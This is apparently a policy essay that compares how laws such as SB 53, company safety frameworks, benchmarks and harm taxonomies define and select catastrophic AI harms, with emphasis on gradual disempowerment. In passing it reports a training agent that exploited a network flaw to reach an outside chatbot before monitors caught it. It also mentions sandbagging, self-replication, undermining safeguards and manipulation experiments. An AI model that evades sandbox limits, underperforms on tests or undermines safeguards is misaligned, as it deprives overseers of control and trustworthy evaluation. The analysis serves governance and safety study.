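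The main weakness of measures of AI adoption is that adoption is not the same as disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, gives the example of a world in which everyone uses AI to write all their code. Programmers in that world might have more power to build what they want. The post suggests testing whether human supervisors rubber-stamp AI decisions by sending them bad decisions and counting how many they catch. This measures influence more directly, because a supervisor who catches nothing has little control.

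Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a more mathematical approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They start from decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A minimal coalition is one that would no longer be decisive if any member left. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

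Take a board of five that decides by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten. Now suppose the company replaces some of the members with AI systems:

| AI members | Minimal coalitions of humans only | Minimal coalitions of AI systems only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first replacement changes a fifth of the board but removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. After the third replacement, the humans can no longer decide anything without an AI system's vote. A company that tracked only the share of human members would see a steady decline and could miss how quickly the humans' power was falling.

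Few important decisions have such clear voting rules. Nobody votes on which songs become popular or which skills employers value. AI can also gain influence without voting, by choosing which options reach the people who decide. Moon and Boudreaux include this in their model as "agenda control". To detect it, an observer would need to know which options the system had left out.

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) proposes an index for culture that is a weighted average of four scores: how much popular work humans create, how far humans decide what gets distributed, how much people interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-produced culture is. Averaging can hide a loss in one score when another rises. If the weights were equal and the score for human creation fell from 0.8 to 0.5 while diversity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the index would not change. Sahoo partly addresses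 this by calling for a review whenever any one score falls too far.

These indexes are proposals for measuring disempowerment and do not yet show that it is happening. Moon and Boudreaux note that no metrics are widely accepted yet. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues have designed another index, *The AI Power Disparity Index*, for how power is divided among groups such as developers and users. It could show that a few companies were gaining power, but it was not designed to show whether people as a whole were losing power to AI.

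### If people agree to it, is it harm?

People routinely hand decisions to others, such as doctors and fund managers, and usually benefit. If they choose to hand more decisions to AI and are happy with the results, a regulator who calls this a catastrophe may seem presumptuous. Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the threat very seriously, predicts in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people would voluntarily keep giving AI more power even if every system faithfully served its user and developer.

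One reply is that people can agree to each step without agreeing to the outcome. Someone who lets an AI system fill in their tax return has not agreed to let AI write tax law. Competition also makes some of the choices less than fully voluntary, since a company that keeps human managers may go bankrupt. People born after the handover would have had no say in it.

Sahoo's more radical reply is that culture shapes what people want, so a culture altered by AI could produce people who are content with it and feel no loss. This could happen, but the argument is dangerous because it lets a regulator treat public approval as a symptom of the problem. Changed values are also weak evidence of harm. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many past cultures would have found modern Western ideas of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible.

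*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment without judging people's values. The definition requires that people lose the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, with no realistic way to regain it. Handing a decision to AI is therefore not permanent disempowerment while people can still reverse it, but once they can't, it may be, even if they consented years earlier.

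### Could people take their influence back?

Gradual disempowerment would be a harmful mistake rather than a permanent loss if a society could reverse it by choosing to. Kulveit and colleagues think it could become effectively irreversible because people would lose the tools they have used to correct governments, such as strikes and revolts. Moon and Boudreaux report that, according to several theories, people might after a certain point no longer have the skills, institutions and political standing needed to take back decisions.

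An economic model that MIT describes shows one way this could happen. When AI gives people good answers, they have less reason to learn things for themselves, but that learning also maintains the knowledge their community shares. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, while very accurate AI makes them worse off because so few keep learning. The model also shows how shared knowledge could have a tipping point, but assessors would need data to know how close a real society was to it.

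In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, pointed to English kings, who began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads, and to landowners, who missed out on most of the wealth that the Industrial Revolution created. Formal ownership did not protect either group. The comparison supports the claim that lost power can be hard to regain, but it is weaker evidence that the loss would be quiet. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and James II lost his throne in the revolution of 1688.

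### Is the thesis too speculative or too vague?

Estimates of the danger differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. Petr Jedlička, who wrote *Why do we need social singularity?*, is far more sceptical. With so little data, both views must rest mostly on judgement.

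Uncertainty about an outcome is a poor reason to leave it out of an assessment, because assessments exist partly to reduce uncertainty. Developers already estimate the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks, despite having little direct evidence about how likely such attacks are.

Vagueness is a more serious problem, especially for a law with penalties. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that institutions serve people fairly well today. If that assumption is wrong, a decline from today's level is harder to interpret. Duvenaud himself concedes that the field is "much less shovel-ready" than work on AI systems that turn against their users.

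A developer told to assess "the risk of gradual disempowerment" would not know which test to run or what result would be acceptable. But it could answer narrower questions, such as how many of its customers let a model make hiring decisions that no human can reverse. The phrase's vagueness is a good argument against simply adding the phrase to a statute, but a weaker one against requiring developers to report specific indicators.

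### Would politics and competition correct it?

Jedlička's main criticism is that the people in these scenarios hardly react. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but Jedlička finds none in their accounts that would slow it down. People have often resisted disruptive technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's displaced workers are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and won limits on its use.

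This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but a weaker reason to expect people to win. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers succeeded because the studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove the need for human labour. Resistance might also turn violent, and any resulting deaths would probably not count under SB 53 either, because people rather than models would have done the killing.

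Competition could help preserve human involvement if customers who wanted human service rewarded companies that provided it. But a company that cut its costs by removing human oversight could undercut those companies, and governments face similar pressure from military rivals. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries held back, the most powerful economies would be the ones whose people had lost the most influence.

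Jedlička expects countries to diverge. The EU protects workers more strongly, and China's government controls its AI companies more tightly, so the same technology may have different effects in each place. This makes a worldwide, permanent loss of influence less likely. But a harm definition need not require the loss to be worldwide. If the people of one large country could no longer change how they were governed, that would be catastrophic in the ordinary sense, even if neighbouring countries had avoided it.

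## How company frameworks and test suites select harms

AI companies were already choosing which catastrophes to test for before SB 53 existed, and the laws still leave much of that choice to them. A company's own framework determines which capabilities its staff measure before a release, how alarming a result must be before they act, and what action they take. OpenAI has published its selection rules in unusual detail, so readers can work out why a particular harm is or isn't on its list.

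### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's main safety policy, covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, the casualty threshold is 40 times that of California's SB 53, and the financial threshold is at least 200 times as high. But OpenAI's definition is broader than SB 53's in two ways. It doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, and it refers to economic damage rather than property damage, so a stock market crash could count.

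OpenAI measures a capability at each major release, and prepares safeguards for it, if the capability belongs to what it calls a Tracked Category. To get there, the capability must create a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of a model's capabilities can closely track the potential for that harm.
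- **Severe:** a plausible scenario in this area leads to harm above the threshold.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once when the outcome occurs, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

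Three areas meet OpenAI's criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI thinks another five, which it calls Research Categories, could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. Four of these concern an AI's own behavior, namely acting alone over long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, surviving and copying itself, and undermining safeguards. The fifth is nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI studies all five and tries to develop tests for them, but it has set no capability thresholds for them.

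Nuclear weapons show how strongly measurability affects the list. Few outcomes are more severe than a nuclear explosion, and OpenAI tracked the risk in 2023. In 2025 it moved the risk to its Research Categories, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. Those barriers are a better reason to give the risk less attention, because secrecy makes a risk harder to assess but no smaller.

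When OpenAI cannot measure one capability well, this can also complicate how it handles others. Its framework requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI widely uses a model with "High" cyber capability inside the company. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the required safeguards. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The framework does mention such autonomy when it describes the cyber risk. But long-range autonomy is a Research Category with no threshold, so outsiders had no agreed way to check whether the model had it.

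### Accidents, structural harm and disempowerment

The blackout discussed earlier killed 200 people, too few to meet OpenAI's severity criterion. In a hypothetical second case, a model's unintentional error blacks out a much larger area and 3,000 people die. The table shows how OpenAI's criteria apply to that accident, to the famine caused by ten food distributors, and to gradual disempowerment.

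| Criterion | Blackout | Ten food distributors | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| Measurable | Partly, by counting a model's errors in a simulated grid | No, because the harm depends on how many firms automate | No, because influence depends on institutions as well as models |
| Severe | Yes | Yes | Only if many people die or the economy suffers |
| Net new | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
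| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people cannot regain their influence |

The net new criterion is the main obstacle for the blackout, because grids failed on an enormous scale long before frontier AI. Known biological weapons also existed before AI, but they can meet the criterion because a model might enable novices to make them, which novices could not do in 2021. A familiar outcome can count as net new if a new kind of attacker can cause it or if it becomes cheaper to cause. These conditions suit attacks much better than accidents, which have no attacker or budget. Even if AI made a familiar type of accident a hundred times more frequent, OpenAI could still decide that the outcome was not net new.

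OpenAI plans its safeguards around two main ways severe harm could occur: a malicious user exploits a model, or a misaligned model causes the harm itself. An aligned model that wrongly forecasts electricity demand fits neither description well.

The famine has the same difficulty with the net new criterion, because the distributors' warehouses needed only fairly ordinary software. It also fails the measurability criterion, because a test of one model's skill at managing stock would give the same result whether two firms used the model or ten.

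Gradual disempowerment can meet the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, because a slow harm qualifies if nobody can reverse it. Replacing people in almost every role would also be net new. Disempowerment is excluded because it fails the measurability criterion and, if people stay alive and prosperous, the severity criterion. By comparison, SB 53 has three conditions that would each exclude it.

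The medical model whose separate errors kill 2,000 patients a year would roughly reach OpenAI's severity threshold, because the company does not require the deaths to come from a single incident. But it would probably fail the "net new" criterion, because medical errors killed many people before AI. The continuing harm also has a feasible remedy, since OpenAI could withdraw the model once somebody noticed the deaths.

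### How persuasion left the list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and rated each as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high for persuasion would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A model rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI said would make it "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

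OpenAI could test for this ability, at least roughly. When it released GPT-4o in 2024, it rated the model medium for persuasion and low in the other three areas, so persuasion was where the model came closest to the company's upper levels.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and did not make it a Research Category. According to the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave; restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations into misuse, such as covert influence operations.

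OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. It was most likely severity, because OpenAI's explanation refers to the framework's "specific definition of severe harms". The 2023 definition covered "severe harm or death of many individuals", which could include the loss of political freedom. The 2025 version replaced this with death or grave injury, and a government that won power through AI-generated propaganda might not injure anyone. The danger that OpenAI described in 2023 could therefore fall outside the new definition even if it is as great as before.

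OpenAI also argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and it supported a technical standard and state bills for labelling AI-generated content. That argument is a good reason for governments to act too, but it does not explain why OpenAI should stop tracking how persuasive its models are. Legislators who want to regulate AI persuasion would find those measurements useful.

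The 2023 framework also had a process for finding "unknown unknowns". OpenAI admitted that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for categories to add. The 2025 version keeps a periodic review of the list, but its Research Categories contain only capabilities already identified. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, says the point of the "unknown unknowns" category was to include threats that nobody had identified yet.

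### OpenAI's documents of 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. It covers risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. California's SB 53 also counts serious injuries. The framework's definition may be wider than these figures, though, because OpenAI introduces them with the word "including".

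OpenAI's two frameworks set different thresholds. An attack that could kill 500 people is a systemic risk under the newer governance framework but falls short of severe harm under the older Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

The new document lists the same four risks as the EU Code. OpenAI thereby restored persuasion, which it had removed 13 months earlier, under the name "harmful manipulation". The definition explicitly includes election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes. This is good evidence that a broad legal definition can widen a company's own. However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", has set no risk tiers for it, and estimates severity and probability only for the other three risks.

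OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing before release. This is partly right for influence operations, because a campaign may consist of thousands of harmless-looking messages from different accounts, and a test of one answer would not reveal it. But monitoring begins only after release, and without earlier measurements OpenAI has little idea how effective such a campaign could be.

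The governance framework is broader than SB 53 in some other ways. Its category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes accidents as well as attacks. OpenAI also says its internal incident response plan covers more kinds of events than the law requires it to report.

The older framework then came under pressure from the July attack on Hugging Face and from early signs that a new model, Astra, had reached the framework's highest cyber threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the document. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra had met the threshold, making it the first model to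 do so.

Here the framework did some of what OpenAI designed it to do. The company had defined a dangerous level of cyber capability in advance, recognised that a model had reached it, and imposed stricter security while it investigated. The changes it described in August concerned monitoring, alignment and the security of training, but not the criteria for choosing harms. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said in late September that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

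OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

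The document also commits OpenAI to investigate any safeguard failure, even if it caused no harm, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. This rule covers near misses much more broadly than SB 53 does. It would cover, for example, an event on September 20, when an agent in training exploited a flaw in a network service to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the work two and a half hours later. Any employee can propose an incident for publication.

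A wider rule about failed safeguards still leaves out harms that occur while every safeguard works. 日本時事新聞 reports that after releasing a model, OpenAI looks for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons, illicit copying of its models and misbehaviour by the models. This search would miss the ten food distributors because they are ordinary customers using a model that follows their instructions.

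### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind test for many of the same dangers as OpenAI, including biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. The three companies differ most clearly on manipulation.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 set capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research and development. It mentioned highly persuasive models as a possible danger but left them out because the capability was not yet well enough understood. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 with version 3, which concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage by a model, and automated research. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate compliance document for regulators, which it published in December 2025.

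Anthropic has studied disempowerment in Claude's conversations more extensively than most companies have studied it in their own products. Yet its scaling policy sets no level of disempowerment at which the company must respond. Anthropic might well act if the rate of severe cases rose tenfold, but the policy wouldn't require it to.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in specified high-stakes settings over the course of their interactions with it, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. This wording has some advantages over a casualty threshold tied to one incident, because it allows for influence that builds up over many exchanges and lets an assessor add up the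 expected harm to many users.

The threshold still concerns what one model can do to the people who use it. If ten companies' assistants each nudged public opinion slightly, each assistant alone might not change anyone's beliefs substantially. Gradual disempowerment could also happen without manipulation, for instance if employers replaced their staff with completely honest AI systems.

Google DeepMind has also shown that researchers can study manipulation before it causes a catastrophe. In experiments reported in 2026, its researchers tested a model in conversations with about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India on subjects such as health and finance. When instructed to manipulate, the model could change some participants' beliefs and behaviour. Laboratory conversations are weak evidence of what would happen in an election, but the results make it harder to argue that companies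 have nothing useful to measure before release.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, notes that two other companies, NVIDIA and Cohere, emphasise the risks of particular uses rather than focusing solely on catastrophes. Such a framework is more likely to cover errors in a medical product, but it may include less about loss of control, as Cohere's does.

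### How well companies justify what they leave out

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and four colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded 12 companies' frameworks. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which were based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 10% means the framework barely acknowledges the matter, and 50% means it deals with it moderately well. One or two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two more checked them for consistency.

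Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are only partly due to the researchers' demanding standards.

One criterion was whether a company documents its reasons for excluding a type of risk. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 scored above 10%, so the other nine gave almost no acceptable justification for what they left out. No company scored above 10% on a separate criterion, a commitment to look for previously unknown types of risk.

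OpenAI and Meta publish essentially the same five criteria for including risks, but neither explains which criterion each excluded risk, such as persuasion, fails. Readers can try to infer this, but they can't tell whether their reasoning matches the company's.

Cohere more explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear risks, along with autonomy and self-replication, because it considers research on how likely they are to cause real harm too immature. This earned no more than 10%, which is a little surprising because Cohere stated both the exclusion and the reason for it. Perhaps the graders thought the reason was poor. Immature research is a reason to do more research, and a company that never studies a risk will keep finding the evidence immature.

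The scores have other limitations. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. They graded what companies promise in writing, so a company with careful but unpublished practices could score badly, and they assessed Anthropic's policy before its February 2026 revision. These are good reasons not to read much into small differences between companies' scores. These limitations matter less for the finding that nine of the 12 companies say almost nothing about what they exclude, because readers can check that in the frameworks.

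Astra, the Indian risk taxonomy (unrelated to OpenAI's model), lists its exclusions more clearly than most of the companies do. It leaves out catastrophic risks, and a critic can object that Indians use many of the same frontier models as everyone else. The critic can also argue that the slow erosion of thinking skills, another exclusion, is worth measuring early. An Indian regulator that adopted the list would need to keep the note about exclusions with it, or officials might later assume that somebody had checked for every risk.

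### The companies' reasons for focusing

OpenAI says it set a high severity threshold so that the worst risks would receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms. In 2023, it said it intended to "go deep" in a few categories, testing the worst case in each, while watching for other risks more generally.

Thorough evaluations are expensive. A serious evaluation of biological risk can require laboratory studies and specialists, and OpenAI runs tests often because it releases models often. Monitoring also takes computing power, and OpenAI estimates that its new system uses about 20% as much as the model activity it monitors. If a company had to examine 50 kinds of catastrophe as carefully as three, it might do all the evaluations badly.

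The best argument for a short list is that a few capabilities are involved in most catastrophes. OpenAI described its 2023 categories as a minimal set of "tripwires", at least one of which would be needed for "any catastrophic risk scenario we could reasonably envision". On this view, a company needs only to notice when its model becomes able to attack well-defended computer systems, without having to predict whether an attacker would target a bank, a hospital or a dam.

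This works well for attacks. But if the 2023 set was minimal, every category in it was necessary, and removing persuasion left at least one scenario without a tripwire. OpenAI may have changed its mind about which scenarios matter, but it hasn't said so. The approach also assumes that catastrophe requires a specific dangerous capability. The food distributors need software that is good at saving money, and gradual disempowerment requires AI that is useful for almost any job. A tripwire for either would have to track how widely people use AI.

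### What a benchmark measures

Even a company that wanted a longer list would look for existing tests, and those tests have hazard lists of their own. AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, has 12 categories:

- violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons;
- non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy, and intellectual property;
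- sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as medicine or law.

The benchmark sends a model thousands of prompts designed to provoke unacceptable answers, and other AI models judge whether each answer breaks the rules for its category. The developer receives a grade based largely on how often its model breaks these rules compared with a reference system. The benchmark's categories cover some harms that SB 53 does not, such as encouraging suicide, but none covers a model that escapes from a test environment, blacks out a power grid by mistake or takes over the work of a government department.

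That is not a flaw in a test of chatbot answers unless people treat the grade as a measure of safety in general. In psychology and education, construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. An exam with only spelling questions may be a reliable test of spelling, giving the same pupils similar marks each time, but still be a poor test of writing.

AI tests have the same problem. Suppose a benchmark scores medical answers on whether they tell the patient to see a doctor. A model could give this advice in every answer and still recommend a fatal dose. The benchmark would have good construct validity as a test of whether models give that advice, but very little as a test of medical safety. Assessors therefore need to state what a test is meant to measure before they can judge its validity.

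OpenAI's measurability criterion makes omitted harms harder to notice. If a company tracks only risks that have good capability tests, its tests can look valid for everything on the list, because the harms nobody knows how to test are on another list or none. The company can truthfully report that its models passed every test of a tracked risk, and a reader may conclude that they pose no serious risk.

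Some harms will remain out of reach even if developers write much better prompts. A typical benchmark score is an average:

S = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n,

where vᵢ is 1 if the model's answer to prompt i breaks the rules and 0 if it does not. S depends on the prompts, the answers and the judge. It does not depend on how many people use the model, which other models they use or what institutions have stopped doing for themselves. Suppose five food distributors adopt a stock-management model in one country and all ten do in another. S is the same for both, but only the second country has a famine.

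A benchmark can still say something about harms that simply add up. If a test accurately estimated how often a chatbot seriously distorts a user's view of reality, an assessor could multiply the rate by the number of conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did to reach their figure of about 76,000 cases a day. The test would have to be large. At the rate of 0.076% that they found, the chance of seeing no severe case in 500 randomly chosen conversations is

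(1 − 0.00076)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.68.

An assessor who read 500 transcripts would therefore probably find nothing, although the harm was reaching tens of thousands of people every day.

Some harms depend on how systems interact, as with the food distributors and the German petrol stations. An assessor can't predict such harms by scaling up a rate measured on one firm's model, and has to observe or simulate the systems together.

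## Designing harm taxonomies that leave less out

Researchers and public bodies have already described AI harm much more broadly than SB 53 or the companies' frameworks do. Most of these accounts impose no duties on anyone, so their writers had little reason to keep them narrow. Legislators could still borrow from them.

### Broad lists and definitions that already exist

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database that combines existing lists of AI risks. It held 967 risks from 43 frameworks when Rao and colleagues used it for their comparison. Its *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks and about 200 categories, bringing the total to more than 1,700. Many entries overlap, so the number of distinct risks is lower.

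Merging lists helps because each list has gaps. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework in its original collection left out about 30% of the risks found across all of them. One cause may be that specialists work apart. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. The ethics papers focused more on injustice and harm that AI already causes, while the safety papers focused more on anticipating what more capable systems might do. A legislature that took advice from only one field could easily miss the harms that field leaves out.

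The repository sorts risks by subject and by cause. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs it, the causal taxonomy records for each risk whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Researchers can also answer "other", which fits a case such as a famine that ten firms cause together.

In the repository, researchers use intent only to classify risks, so an accidental blackout is labeled "unintentional" and stays on the list. Under SB 53, the lack of a guilty state of mind helps exclude the same blackout from the assessment. A taxonomy can therefore record cause and intent in detail without leaving out any risks, as long as nobody uses those labels to decide which risks to include.

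The initiative has also worked with CSET to match more than 1,000 governance documents to lists of risks, as CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes. Such a map can reveal a risk that no law mentions, but it is less useful for finding partial gaps, because a law can cover loss of control and still leave out most of the ways it could happen.

The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which one or more AI systems directly or indirectly lead to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or series of events that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, and the notes expressly include near misses.

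This wording covers four of the five test cases fairly easily. The blackout disrupts critical infrastructure, and the medical errors are a series of events, a phrase the OECD chose partly so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. The model that escapes and hurts nobody counts as a hazard. The ten firms' famine harms people's health, and the definition allows for indirect causes and several AI systems. Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify. It might count as harm to communities, but the OECD's most serious class, an "AI disaster", requires disruption that may test or exceed a society's capacity to cope. A society whose people had lost their influence could still be rich and orderly, so it would seem to be coping well.

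The OECD could use such a broad definition because it was writing for people who monitor incidents, and it left each country to decide which ones to regulate. The definition sets no minimum severity, so an incident can be anything from false claims that damage one person's reputation to a famine. The OECD's later reporting framework, OECD (2025), has 29 criteria for describing incidents, which helps analysts tell such cases apart afterwards.

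A broad definition looks riskier when penalties back it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on September 29, 2025, the day California enacted SB 53. The bill would require developers of the largest models to join a Department of Energy testing programme and fine them at least $1 million a day for refusing. The department would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term has no minimum death toll and covers threats to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure, deception by an AI system, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

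The bill would clearly cover the blackout and the escape. It also comes closer than SB 53 to covering gradual disempowerment, but the word "and" could let a developer argue that civil liberties, competition and labour markets must all erode at once. The programme would also test one system at a time ("a given" system), so it could still miss what ten firms' systems do together.

The bill's definition of loss of control is far too broad because it includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". That covers a chatbot that writes 120 words when somebody asked for 100. If the department counted such events, Congress would learn almost nothing about danger from the total. As of February 2026, AGORA still listed the bill as proposed.

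### Losses before causes

Leveson, the engineer who treats safety as a control problem, developed a method of hazard analysis that postpones the question of cause. It is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, and an analyst carries it out in this order:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid, such as deaths or the failure of an essential service.
2. Identify the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment.
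3. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions and what feedback comes back.
4. Find unsafe control actions. An instruction can be unsafe because a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time.
5. Work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) warns that naming detailed causes while identifying hazards will "overly restrict the analysis". It also advises against words such as "unintended" and "accidental" when describing a hazard, since an aircraft that flies too close to another is in danger whatever the reason.

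For the power grid, the loss is deaths from a power failure, and the hazard is demand exceeding the supply the lines can carry. One unsafe control action is the model failing to order extra generation before the evening peak. The analyst then looks for possible causes. The weather forecast might be wrong, an attacker might have altered it, or the model might be pursuing some goal of its own. The same search therefore covers accidents, attacks and misalignment. SB 53 also names losses, but it restricts them to weapons, listed crimes and evasion of control before any analysis begins.

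The fourth step matters especially for AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that AI and its human controllers can work at very different speeds, so a correct order to stop may arrive too late.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three machine learning systems: a tool that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns how much insulin to inject, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the steps carried over with some adaptation and could reveal hazards that build up from several separate problems. They also found that people disagree about which outcomes of AI are unacceptable, whereas in aviation everyone agrees that a plane crash is. STPA helps an analyst work from a list of losses, but someone still has to choose which losses to include.

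Analysts also have to decide where the system ends, which affects the losses they count. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. This produced findings that no test of a model could, such as that public documents named somebody who could expand a deployment before an audit, but nobody who could cut it back. But Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary around the developer, so they studied the developer's own losses, such as stolen intellectual property or lost control of its code. They treated deaths, and humanity's loss of control over critical infrastructure, as losses for society, a "higher-level stakeholder".

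That boundary was a sensible way to keep one paper manageable, but a statute with the same boundary would leave out most catastrophes, despite using a method designed to be thorough. Carlucci and colleagues add that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards in the same material. A regulator could therefore ask two teams to work separately and then compare their lists.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) says that scientific comparisons of the new tools with older ones are only beginning. The case for putting losses first therefore rests more on the method's logic than on a record of catastrophes it has prevented.

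### Adding up harm across events and units

A definition that starts from losses still needs a way to measure them. To replace the single-incident rule, a legislature could count all the deaths and serious injuries to which one model materially contributes in any 12 months. If separate events harm n₁, n₂, … nₖ people in that time, the rule would be

n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ > 50.

A single incident that harms more than 50 people within the year meets the yearly total by itself, so the yearly total covers nearly everything that SB 53's threshold covers. The exception is a single event whose victims die over several years, such as a release of radioactive material, so the drafters should keep the per-incident rule as an alternative.

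Popular models are more likely to exceed a threshold based on yearly totals, even if they are no riskier for each user. Suppose two medical models each kill one user in a million every year. The model with 20 million users causes 20 deaths and stays below the threshold, while the one with 100 million users causes 100 and exceeds it. This would be unfair if the threshold triggered a ban, but it is much easier to defend if the threshold triggers an assessment, because an error in the more popular model does more damage.

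Adding across units is also possible, and would cover the earlier example of a cyberattack that reached 90% of both SB 53 thresholds but counted under neither. If h is the amount of harm in each unit and T is the threshold for that unit, a combined rule would be

h₁/T₁ + h₂/T₂ + … > 1.

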